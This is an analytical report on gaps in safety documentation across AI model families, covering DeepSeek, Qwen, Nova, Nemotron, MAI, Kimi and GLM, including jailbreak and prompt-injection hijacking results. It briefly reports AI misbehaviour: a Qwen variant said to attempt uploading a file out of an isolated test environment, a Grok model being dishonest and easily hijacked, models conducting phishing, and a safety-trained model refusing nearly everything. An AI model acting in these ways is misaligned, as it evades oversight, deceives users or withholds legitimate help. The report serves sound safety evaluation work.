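DeepSeek released seven related models with R1, and none of them appears in the safety tables. One of them, R1-Zero, was an earlier experiment in teaching a model to reason by trial and error. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format, but not for refusing dangerous requests.

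The other six are distilled models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The supplement has detailed scores for all six on maths, science and coding. The smallest, which can run on an ordinary laptop, scored 83.9% on a set of maths problems, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o.

R1's results are a poor guide to how safe the distilled models are. R1 was trained with a safety reward model during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the rewards they receive. DeepSeek skipped this stage for the distilled models because it only wanted to show that distillation worked. Any safety behavior they have must come from the 800,000 training examples or from the original Qwen and Llama models, and training on those examples could have weakened what the original models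 provided. Independent researchers have since tested some of the distilled models.

### Did the Nature paper start a habit?

So far, DeepSeek does not appear to have continued publishing safety results after the Nature paper. It released V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp in the same month as that paper, and its notes on them contain no safety results. The next full papers would have been the natural place to include them.

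*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) covers V3.2, the experimental V3.2-Exp and Speciale, an edition that uses much more computation. The main evaluation lists about 20 benchmarks for maths, coding, search and tool use. None is a safety test, although DeepSeek had trained V3.2 to work as an agent in more than 1,800 simulated environments. R1's inability to use tools had been an excuse for omitting a hijacking score, but V3.2 could use them, and its users would have had good reason to want one.

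Speciale needed its own tests even more, because DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data, without the agent and "human alignment" data it used for V3.2. Speciale reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but readers can't tell from the main results whether leaving out the alignment data made it more likely to answer harmful questions. DeepSeek limited the risk a little by offering Speciale without tool calls, at a temporary API address that closed after two weeks.

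The same paper shows that DeepSeek does compare related models when the result matters to it. V3.2-Exp introduced a more efficient way of processing long texts. To check whether the change had made the model worse than V3.1-Terminus, DeepSeek ran both on standard benchmarks, compared their ratings from human voters, and cited independent tests on long documents. The two models were about equally capable. DeepSeek did not run the 1,120 safety questions on both models, though this would have been easy to add.

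*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the preview versions of V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion. It has sections on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding agents, but no safety section. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is three to six months behind the best closed models. The developers of those models were by then routinely testing whether their models could help with biological weapons or hacking, and V4-Pro was close enough to them in reasoning for such tests to matter.

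Results for the previews would have gone out of date quickly anyway. The final V4-Flash had the same size and design as its preview, and DeepSeek repeated only the last phase of training. Yet DeepSeek reports that the final model's agent scores were far above those of the much larger V4-Pro preview.

DeepSeek's release notes from the summer of 2026 include one safety-relevant measure, scores on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real software. V4-Flash scored 76.7 in July, V4-Pro 83.3 in August and V4.1-Flash 88.1 in September. V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in its new family but outscored the larger V4-Pro, so testing only V4-Pro would have understated the risk from the cheaper V4.1-Flash.

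DeepSeek lists its models' hacking scores as achievements, alongside those for maths and coding, and doesn't discuss misuse. Meta, by contrast, added safeguards to Muse Spark 1.1 after a rise in hacking ability similar to that of DeepSeek's models. Readers can tell from DeepSeek's scores roughly how capable its models are at hacking, but not whether they would refuse to help a criminal. The note on the October update has no hacking scores.

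### Other disclosures and possible reasons for the gaps

DeepSeek has also published a "model algorithm disclosure", apparently in connection with China's rules on labelling AI-generated content. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of its training data, removes personal information where it can, and uses both software and human reviewers to reduce bias. These are precautions rather than test results. CRFM gave DeepSeek points on 4 of 15 indicators about training data, two of them for details in the R1 papers.

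DeepSeek has no known risk framework like xAI's or Meta's. The closest equivalent is the ethics statement in the revised R1 paper, where DeepSeek warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more practical. The statement doesn't set a level of risk at which DeepSeek would withhold a model.

DeepSeek's papers discuss chips, training methods and efficiency at length, so its safety documentation may be thin because it is a research company writing for other researchers. But technical papers can include safety tests, as Meta's Llama 3 paper and the R1 supplement did. DeepSeek added the R1 results only in the peer-reviewed version, so the reviewers may have asked for them. That would help explain why safety results didn't reappear in papers that DeepSeek released on its own.

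A shortage of staff is a weaker explanation. The R1 paper credits nearly 200 people, but its summary of the core authors' work mentions nobody working on safety, so the cause looks more like priorities. DeepSeek already has the questions, the jailbreak templates and an automatic judge, so it could test a new model with little extra work.

Another possibility is that DeepSeek gives its results to Chinese regulators instead of the public. There is some indirect evidence for this in its November 2026 announcement, where DeepSeek reminds developers with public services of their obligations, including content safety review and registration of the model. DeepSeek's own app presumably had to meet similar requirements, so regulators may hold unpublished test results. But dealing with regulators evidently didn't prevent DeepSeek from publishing its results for R1.

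## What does Alibaba publish about the sizes and editions of Qwen?

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, releases its language models under the name Qwen. Anyone can download most of them, and Alibaba publishes long tables of benchmark scores for even the smallest. It publishes far fewer safety results. The only known ones for the main Qwen3 models are for a single size, Qwen3-4B, and appear in Alibaba's paper on Qwen3Guard, a separate safety filter.

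### How the family is organised

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists eight sizes of Qwen3 as of May 2025, from 0.6 billion parameters to 235 billion for the flagship. Six are "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every word. The other two use only some of their parameters at a time. The flagship's full name, Qwen3-235B-A22B, means that 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active at once. Users can set any of the eight to reason before answering or to reply immediately.

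That count leaves out many models. Alibaba also releases base versions of several sizes, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. It later added dated updates such as Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which cannot switch between the two modes, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes. Alibaba also publishes editions for images (Qwen3-VL), audio (Qwen3-Omni) and translation (Qwen-MT), and the previous generation had its own coding and maths models. Qwen3Guard alone added six models by October 2025.

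Alibaba calls its largest models Max and offers most of them only through its own service. Qwen3-Max has a trillion parameters and closed weights. Alibaba also has Plus models.

By November 2026 Alibaba had moved on through Qwen3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 to Qwen4. The newer generations also come in many sizes. For an experiment on how models describe themselves, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) lists five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, each with a base version.

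### The Qwen3 report

The Qwen3 report documents the capabilities of the small models very well. Alibaba gives scores for all eight sizes, with thinking on and off, on more than 20 benchmarks. Twelve of the report's 37 tables each cover a single language, so a reader can look up how well the 0.6B model does maths in Thai.

None of the report's 37 tables covers safety, such as whether the models refuse to explain how to make a bomb. The tests grouped under "alignment", a word that often refers to safety, measure how well a model follows instructions, how well it writes and whether people would like its answers. The nearest thing to a safety result comes from an in-house test of whether a model notices a false premise in a question instead of making something up. Qwen3-32B scored 68.1 with thinking on and 66.4 with it off. Alibaba gives no score on this test for the other seven sizes.

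The report has almost nothing on safety training either. Alibaba says it labelled its training text for safety and other qualities to help choose what to include. In the last stage of training, it rewarded the larger models on more than 20 kinds of task. The goals it describes are following instructions and formats, pleasing users, using tools and handling specialised jobs such as answering from retrieved documents, with no mention of refusing harmful requests.

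The later paper on Qwen3Guard suggests that Alibaba did train its chat models to be safe but hadn't described that training. The paper says that "safety-aligned Instruct models rarely generate unsafe output" to explain why Alibaba's researchers used base models, including one from the Qwen2.5 generation, when they needed examples of harmful text. This is also a good reason to test base versions separately, but no safety results from Alibaba are known for any of them.

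Alibaba distilled six of the eight sizes from larger models. It first trained them on the larger models' answers, then had them write their own answers and trained them to match the probabilities that Qwen3-32B or the flagship would give each next word. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the full training process. Alibaba doesn't describe the prompts in enough detail to tell whether the distilled models could have picked up the larger models' refusals this way. Its comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning used only maths and coding questions.

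Users can also set a "thinking budget". When the model reaches this limit, the software cuts off its reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer immediately. Alibaba writes that this ability emerged without the models being trained for it. It plots how the flagship's scores in maths, science and coding rise with the budget, but does not report whether an interrupted model is more likely to give a harmful answer.

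### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba described its safety filter in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), about five months after the Qwen3 report. Like Meta's Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard is a separate model that classifies messages to and from a chatbot. It comes in three sizes (0.6B, 4B and 8B) and two types. The "Gen" type reads a whole message and writes a verdict. The "Stream" type checks each word fragment as the chatbot produces it, so the software can stop a harmful answer partway through.

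Most filters label content safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some products would allow and others wouldn't. A developer can run it in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which lets it through. The filter also classifies the kind of harm, with categories that include violence, self-harm, personal information, copyright and "politically sensitive topics".

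Alibaba reports F1 scores out of 100, which combine how many harmful messages a filter catches with how many of the messages it flags are actually harmful. On seven sets of English prompts, the 8B Gen model averaged 90.0 and the best rival 87.0. But Alibaba counted the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes for each set, while the rivals had only one setting. Either mode alone would have averaged about 86, slightly below the best rival. Alibaba discloses this and gives a reasonable explanation, that definitions of harmful content vary between the test sets. On English answers, Qwen3Guard would have come first in strict mode alone.

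The biggest lead is on Alibaba's own set of political answers in Chinese, where the 8B model scored 90.4 in strict mode and the best rival scored 46.5. Alibaba defines the political category as deliberately spreading false information about governments, history or public figures. Alibaba wrote both the definition and the test, so its rivals were likely to do badly. A developer outside China may also disagree with Alibaba about which statements are false.

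These scores show that Qwen3Guard is a good filter, but not how safe the Qwen chat models are. An F1 score measures how well the filter sorts existing messages, many of them from other companies' models. If Alibaba released a new Qwen model that answered every harmful question, Qwen3Guard's score would not change. The filter also protects only the people who install it, and it checks only for certain kinds of content. It has no category for a model that lies to its user or obeys instructions planted in a web page.

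### The one size with safety results

The Qwen3Guard report does contain one real test of a chat model. Alibaba wanted to show that developers could use the filter in training, by rewarding a model for answers that the filter classifies as safe. It tested Qwen3-4B before and after this training on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. To avoid grading the model with the filter used to train it, Alibaba used two other judges. The table gives the results from one of them, WildGuard, with Qwen3-4B's thinking off and on.

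| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, thinking off | Safe, thinking on | Refusals, thinking off | Refusals, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 59.0% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Trained for safety alone | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 95.2% |
| Trained for safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 97.4% | 5.3% | 6.2% |

In the first row, more than a third of the original model's answers were unsafe, and the share rose slightly with thinking on. The second judge, a larger Qwen model, rated only 47.5% of the answers safe with thinking off and 43.8% with it on. The share rated safe therefore depends a lot on the judge, but both judges rated more answers safe with thinking off.

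Training for safety alone produced a model that refused almost everything. When Alibaba also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, both judges rated the model far safer, and it still answered most requests. With thinking on, its scores dropped modestly, from 55.9 to 51.2 on a set of hard science questions and by about two points on competition maths.

Alibaba fixed a serious weakness in Qwen3-4B using few resources, but it released the improved version as a separate model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, with its own page on Hugging Face. People who download Qwen3-4B still get the version without the fix. In *Improve model card*, a Hugging Face employee, nielsr, proposed adding tags such as "safety" to the SafeRL page to make the model easier to find.

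Alibaba may have had a good reason to keep the safer version separate from the original, since researchers and developers who had built on the original would not want it to change. But as far as is known, it has published no similar figures or safer versions for the other seven sizes. The paper includes figures for the original Qwen3-4B only as a baseline for the filter, and someone choosing between Qwen3 models would have no particular reason to look there.

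### Reports and cards since Qwen3.5

Alibaba's documents for the newer Qwen generations are more scattered. In this table, as in Meta's, "unsettled" means that a document exists but may not include safety scores.

| Model | Alibaba's documents | Safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3 report; Qwen3Guard report | October 2025 |
| Other seven Qwen3 sizes | Qwen3 report | None known |
| Qwen3 base versions | Qwen3 report | None known |
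| Qwen3.5-9B | Model card; blog post | Unsettled |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Technical report | Unsettled |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Model card | Unsettled |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Unclear | None known |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No report or card at launch | None known |
| Qwen4-Max | Launch post | Unsettled |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Model card | Unsettled |

No safety results from Alibaba are known for Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-Omni, Qwen-MT or the coding models either.

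The small Qwen3.5-9B has a card on Hugging Face. According to the reading list in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the card cites a blog post as the official source for the Qwen3.5 series. One edition has a full report, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* by Han, Yang and colleagues (2026). Because Omni is a specialised edition, any safety tests in that report would be weak evidence about the 9B text model.

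Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from April 2026, is a typical recent model for coding. In its card, Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) promises programmers a more "intuitive, responsive, and genuinely productive" experience and lists compatible software. Alibaba released the latest model of this size, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It has four levels of reasoning effort, plus an option for no reasoning. A thorough safety test would need to cover at least the lowest and highest settings, because thinking changed the results for Qwen3-4B.

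Alibaba documents its Max models less thoroughly, although they are the most capable. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and came out on 3 August 2026. Alibaba advertised its ability to work for long periods without human intervention, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026), written soon after the launch, found that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card. It also lists the model's weights as available under a custom licence, so Alibaba may have since added a card to the download page.

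Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 with closed weights. Qwen3.8-Max had open weights, but Qwen3-Max did not, and neither did Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* (2026). Stan (2026) is therefore only partly right, in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, to present the closed weights as a break with earlier flagships.

Alibaba discussed safety at the Qwen4-Max launch. Stan reports that the company kept training data on defending computer systems, removed data meant to improve attack skills, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is more than Alibaba disclosed about Qwen3, and it suggests that the company now takes these dangers seriously. But the disclosure doesn't cover how well the measures worked. The filtering of hacking data especially needs testing, because a model that can find flaws to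 fix them has most of the skills needed to exploit them.

The small model, the coding model and the closed flagship each have a document, so all three pass the first of the five questions. The second question is unsettled for all three models, and the remaining questions can't be answered until someone finds a safety score.

Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Alibaba, said in October 2026 that another variant, the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. No safety results from Alibaba are known for that model, so there is nothing to compare Cohere's finding with.

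### Alibaba's account of its own practice

On an undated page called *Model Governance*, Alibaba lists six principles for managing its models, including "safety and reliability". It names a "safety evaluation phase" as one stage of its work, but the page contains no test results. Most of the page covers what customers may do with Qwen. For example, they may not use it for fraud or surveillance, and a qualified person must review its output before anyone relies on it for a medical or legal decision.

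Alibaba enforces these rules with automated checks, human reviewers and reports from users, and it can suspend an account. These measures may work well for Max, which customers use through Alibaba's service, but they do little about someone running Qwen3-4B on a laptop, who needs no account and whose prompts Alibaba never sees.

### What other developers inherit

Gaps in Qwen's documentation matter more because many people build on the models. Alibaba released all the Qwen3 models in the May 2025 report under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone modify them and sell the result. DeepSeek built several of its distilled R1 models on older Qwen models, and the Qwen3 report lists three of those as competitors. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the filter that came closest to Qwen3Guard on English prompts, is also derived from Qwen.

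Those who redistribute Qwen models often refer readers to Alibaba's documentation. In its catalogue entry *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, NVIDIA describes the model as ready for commercial use, states that it did not develop the model, and links to Qwen's card. Similarly, mlx-community, a group that converts models for Apple computers, refers readers to the original card for details in *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-4bit*, its card for a quantised copy. Another user has uploaded the same card with a further copy. Readers who follow these links to look for safety results may find none on Alibaba's card, and any results there would be for the original model, not the 4-bit copy.

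The missing results also make it harder for careful developers to check their own work. Suppose a company retrains Qwen3-8B on its customer service records and finds that the new model answers a third of harmful requests. Without a score for the original, the company can't tell whether its training caused the problem or the problem was already there. The company could and should test the original itself, but every other company that builds on Qwen3-8B would have to do the same, when Alibaba could run the test once and publish the result.

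## How do other developers document their model families?

Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and two Chinese developers of open-weight models, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, also release their own models in families. Amazon's report on Nova 2 Lite, one of the cheaper models in its family, is the most informative safety document known from these five companies. Developers more often test the flagship and refer users of the smaller models to those results.

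The table below applies the five questions to each family. "Unsettled" again means a document exists but may not contain safety scores. A dash means the question can't be answered until a safety score is found.

| Model | Document | Safety results | Covered by name | Released checkpoint tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Family report; its own risk report | Yes, with figures | Yes | Not stated | 56 days for the figures |
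| Amazon Nova 2 Pro and Omni | Family report | In words only | Yes | Not stated | No figures to date it from |
| Amazon Nova 2 Sonic | Family report | In words only; no severe-risk tests | Partly | Not stated | No figures to date it from |
| Amazon Ergo | Launch post; card | Unsettled | – | – | – |
| Microsoft MAI-Thinking-1 | Card; technical paper | Unsettled | – | – | – |
| Microsoft MAI-Image-2 | Card | Has a safety section; scores unsettled | – | – | – |
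| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra | A card and technical report each | Unsettled | – | – | – |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Card; technical report promised at launch | Unsettled | – | – | – |
| Z.ai GLM-5 series | Card; technical report; shared repository | Unsettled | – | – | – |

### Amazon's report on Nova 2 Lite

Amazon describes the four models in its Nova 2 family in a joint technical report and model card. Lite is a low-cost reasoning model, Pro is the flagship, Omni can also generate images, and Sonic holds spoken conversations. The report has 13 tables on ability and speed. The safety chapter's only table shows how well the models classify harmful messages, which Amazon concedes is "not directly related to model safety".

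Amazon tested Lite, Pro and Omni for severe risks against its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research. It reports, in words rather than numbers, that "Nova 2" stayed below all three. That name also covers Sonic, which Amazon didn't test against the framework. Amazon adapted its automated red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) to Sonic's speech features, but it doesn't report the results.

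Amazon launched Nova 2 Lite on 2 December 2025 (AWS, *Nova 2 Lite*) and published its scores 56 days later, on 27 January 2026, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares Lite with two older models, Nova 1.0 Pro and the previous flagship, Nova Premier.

| Test (higher means more capable) | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
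|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, working alone | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench test whether a model can deal with a mistake in a laboratory procedure. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges.

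Lite matched or beat Premier on most of these tests seven months after Premier's release, though it costs a seventh as much to use. Amazon could not safely have assumed from the name and price that Lite had less knowledge of dangerous subjects than its old flagship.

For the biology, chemistry and security-knowledge tests, Krishna and colleagues used Lite's best result across its low, medium and high reasoning settings. That is the right choice when testing for dangerous capabilities, because someone who wants to misuse a model will pick whichever setting works best.

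Some of their descriptions understate the model's results. They mention that expert virologists average 22.1% on the virology test, but not that Lite beat them. They describe the Cybench result as a "7.5% performance uplift", but the 7.5 is a difference in percentage points. Lite solved four challenges on its own, up from one for its predecessors, and six with guidance, up from three. These scores are still low compared with the 92.9% that Meta reported for Muse Spark 1.1, though the two companies may have run the test differently.

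Benchmarks can't show whether a model would help a person plan an attack. Amazon therefore hired Nemesys Insights to run an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Nearly 800 people took part. Nemesys concluded that Lite was below the overall threshold for weapons of mass destruction, but found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of people's attack plans. Amazon then strengthened its filters and monitored those topics more closely in response.

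Amazon deserves credit for publishing this finding, but it doesn't give the size of the effect or indicate that Nemesys repeated the study with the new filters in place. Krishna and colleagues also write in their conclusion that the model "does not enable material uplift for weaponization". This is compatible with the finding if "material" refers to Amazon's threshold, which a model crosses only when it enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. But the conclusion doesn't mention the radiological result.

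To assess Lite's hacking ability, Amazon's testers connected it to practice networks on the training site Hack The Box. The model first worked alone, then with extra context where it had failed, and finally alongside a human. It helped only marginally, mainly with cloud security.

Amazon tested Lite's AI research ability with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, and gave the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In one task, Lite had to repair a damaged model using a smaller, intact one. It identified that the two models' parts were labelled differently, but then tried to copy weights across without checking that their shapes matched, and failed. METR agreed that Lite was below the threshold, based mainly on material from Amazon, including information to help rule out the possibility that poor testing had led Amazon to seriously underestimate the model.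 METR acknowledges that it reviewed Amazon's work rather than testing Lite independently.

The weakest passages treat the model's failures as good behaviour. In one hacking challenge, Lite gave a length as 4 bytes when the correct answer was 8. Krishna and colleagues describe this as having "avoided completing the final flag extraction step". Elsewhere they attribute its limited progress against access controls to "responsible security testing practices". A model that refuses to break in and one that is unable to will get the same score on Cybench, but the second may succeed after its next update.

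The report also has no figures on honesty or on resistance to planted instructions. Krishna and colleagues write that their results are "indicative" of the model behind Nova Act, a product that operates a web browser for its user, because that model is a custom version of Lite. That may be fair for knowledge of chemistry, but a browser agent also needs to be tested for whether planted instructions can hijack it, and the report includes no such test.

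Despite these faults, the report is a good example for other developers, and they could do most of the same work. It has eight authors and is nine pages long. A small company probably couldn't pay for a study with 800 participants, but the scores in the table come from a few thousand questions and 40 hacking challenges. Any developer that can train a model comparable to Lite should be able to afford those tests.

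### What happened to the rest of Nova

Krishna and colleagues promised safety reports on other Nova models "as they are made generally available". Pro and Omni were still in preview in mid-2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*, a weak source. If that is correct, the promise didn't yet apply to them, even though some customers were already using them. The same page lists Sonic as generally available.

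*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 30 July 2026) reported that Amazon was retiring most of the family, including Premier and Omni, to concentrate on one new frontier model. Amazon may therefore never publish the promised report on Omni. People who used Omni in preview have only Amazon's written assurance that it was below the thresholds.

Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, may be the new model. Amazon (2026) describes it as an open-weight model for software engineering and office work, and reports a score of 74.2% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Nova 2 Lite report can't replace tests of Ergo, which is much more capable than Nova 2 Lite.

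Amazon also can't add filters and monitoring to downloaded copies of Ergo, which is how it dealt with Lite's radiological result. It would have needed to find any problem before the release, so safety results for Ergo would be more useful than they were for Lite. It is unclear whether Ergo's card contains any safety results.

### NVIDIA's pass marks

NVIDIA released its Nemotron 3 family of open-weight models from the smallest up. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the paper that introduced the family, came out with Nano, the smallest model, and announced that Super and Ultra would follow. On their cards, NVIDIA dates Super to 11 March 2026 and Ultra to 4 June (NVIDIA, 2026). This order was useful because NVIDIA had no flagship card to borrow from when Nano came out, so it had to write about the small model first.

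NVIDIA also fills in standard question sheets about its models. In the safety sheet for one small model, NVIDIA describes a test called AEGIS 1.0, which covers 13 categories of harmful content. The model must score at least 95% overall, with no failures on sexual content involving minors. Someone also reviews every exchange about suicide and self-harm, and NVIDIA runs the tests with reasoning on and off. Testing both settings is worth copying, since switching off reasoning changed the scores of Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-4B.

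However, 95% is only the pass mark, so it doesn't help customers choose between two Nemotron models that both passed. The sheet would look the same for a model that fails one question in a thousand and a model that fails one in twenty. Customers still learn the worst overall score NVIDIA would accept, which is more than Alibaba gives for most Qwen3 sizes.

NVIDIA leaves a similar gap in another sheet, which covers how one of its text-generating models works and whom it might disadvantage. The sheet includes a question about which groups NVIDIA tested for comparable outcomes. NVIDIA lists nine characteristics, including age, disability and religion, but doesn't say how comparable the outcomes were.

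NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, links to 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the model, a base model, and a reward model, which scores other models' answers. Safety results for the finished Ultra would not apply to the base model. The difference between the 4-bit and 16-bit versions may matter less than usual, because NVIDIA used the 4-bit format during Ultra's initial training instead of only rounding the weights afterwards. Running the same safety tests on both versions would be an easy way to check.

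### Microsoft's shared framework

Microsoft states in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, the launch post for seven MAI models, that the models share "the same evaluation framework". IT Brief UK lists them as a reasoning model (MAI-Thinking-1), a coding model (MAI-Code-1-Flash), two image models, a speech-to-text model and two voice models.

Microsoft can't have run the same tests on all seven models under the framework, because their risks differ. A voice model might help someone impersonate a relative, for example, while a speech-to-text model only produces text. Microsoft presumably follows a common procedure and, sensibly, chooses tests to suit each product. But mentioning a framework doesn't show that Microsoft ran a particular test on any particular model, so a customer still needs a document for each one.

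The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* links to a model card and a technical paper for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2 June 2026) is a new card rather than an extension of the one for the model's predecessor.

The predecessor's card, Microsoft's *MAI Image 2 Model Card*, has a section on safety evaluation and red-teaming. Microsoft's tests focused on the "safeguards in place in the product deployments", which is the right test for people who use those products. But as with DeepSeek's R1 and its risk-control system, the results may not apply to a customer who uses the same model with different filters.

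In the same launch post, Microsoft announced Frontier Tuning, which lets customers train its models further on their own work. Each company that does this will have its own variant, so Microsoft could not cover them all in a model card. But scores for the original models would give these customers a baseline, which companies retraining Qwen3-8B lack.

Microsoft named MAI-Vision-1 among its in-house models in October 2025 but had apparently published no separate card for it by July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*.

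### Moonshot and Z.ai

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. K3, which followed a year later, has 2.8 trillion. By December 2026 Moonshot also had K3.1 Pro, which scored 77.9% on DeepSWE in Amazon's comparison, ahead of Ergo and every closed model listed.

Moonshot launched K3 in its own apps and API on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July and left further details of the evaluations to a later technical report. Releasing the weights after the hosted model can be good for safety, because the developer can still fix problems that testers find before the weights are out. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes K3 before its weights were released. However, early users had access to the model before the full account of its testing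 was available.

At launch, K3 ran at its maximum reasoning effort by default, with low and high settings to follow. Tests at the maximum would be a reasonable guide to the most K3 can do, but a less reliable one to whether it refuses harmful requests at the lower settings, since less reasoning made some Grok models safer and others less safe.

Moonshot AI documents the coding benchmarks carefully in K3's model card. It names the software that ran each model and identifies which rivals' scores came from other organisations. For one test, it also gives the date of the version it used, 9 July, and notes that this was before the final release. The same level of detail would answer most questions about safety tests, but it is unclear whether the card or the technical report includes any.

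NVIDIA's own page for K3, based on Moonshot's card, lists "Undisclosed" under the headings for how Moonshot collected and labelled its test data. This is honest, but the 2024 study of 32,000 model cards measured documentation by counting completed sections, and a program using that method could easily count "Undisclosed" as a completed answer. That study also predates every model in the table above, so its findings are now mostly of historical interest.

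Z.ai covers several versions of its model in one repository, *GLM 5*, so readers have to check which version each result belongs to. The repository reports that GLM-5 finished a simulated year of running a vending machine business with $4,432, and it also offers downloads of GLM-5.2 at two levels of precision. The vending machine result measures profit and doesn't show whether GLM-5 dealt honestly with its customers and suppliers. The model card, *GLM-5*, refers readers to a technical report on the model's engineering. By December 2026 the series had reached GLM-5.3.

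GLM-5.1, from April 2026, is a good example of an update that needs its own tests. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai's main claim for it is that it can keep improving its work over "hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls". If 100 of those calls brought in planted instructions, each with an independent 1% chance of hijacking the model, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%. An attack success rate that looks low in a short test can therefore be worrying in a model built for long jobs, and a score for GLM-5 over a few steps would be a poor guide to how GLM-5.1 would do over thousands.

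METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA but not Moonshot or Z.ai. A policy doesn't guarantee test results, as xAI's record shows, but it can shape what a company reports. Amazon's framework covers three dangers, and the Nova 2 Lite report has a chapter on each. The report has no chapter on honesty or hijacking, which are not among the three.

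## Can a safety result for one model stand for its siblings?

A safety result for one model can usually stand for a sibling if the result concerns dangerous knowledge and the sibling has measurably less of that knowledge. Results on honesty, jailbreaks and hijacking don't transfer well, because a small change to a model can make them much better or much worse.

### The carry-over argument

Developers that leave a variant untested usually argue that a related model's safety results also apply to it. Meta did this for the two small Llama 3.2 models, OpenAI for its pro settings and Amazon for Nova Act.

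The strongest case for applying a flagship's safety result to a variant is that both learned from the same data and had the same safety training, so they should behave in much the same way. The variant is also less capable, so it can do less damage when it behaves badly. On this view, if the flagship is safe enough to release, the variant must be too. Testing also costs money, and nobody would expect Alibaba to run an 800-person study of weapons planning on all eight sizes of Qwen3.

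This argument is reasonable, but lower capability alone isn't enough to support it. A model's risk also depends on what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold and how people use it, and lower capability doesn't limit any of these. Grok Code Fast 1 scored below Grok 4 on every test of dangerous capability that xAI ran, yet it was dishonest far more often and attackers hijacked it more than ten times as often.

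Lower capability makes a variant safer only by leaving it too weak to cause some harms. Carrying out a phishing conversation takes little skill. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* tested whether models would do it, and Llama 3.3 70B and a model distilled from R1 each did so at least 96% of the time.

The claim that sibling models share the same safety training is often wrong too. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that Qwen3-8B was trained on the outputs of a much larger teacher model, without any of the reinforcement learning that the teacher went through.

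### Distilled models

Independent researchers have tested the six distilled R1 models, which DeepSeek released without safety results, and compared each with the Qwen or Llama model it was built on.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* compared DeepSeek's largest distilled model with Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek built it from. The distilled model was less safe on all four benchmarks. It responded safely to 46.0% of 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies, compared with 52.9% for Llama. On 500 attempts to misuse a code interpreter, it responded safely 43.2% of the time, compared with 70.4% for Llama.

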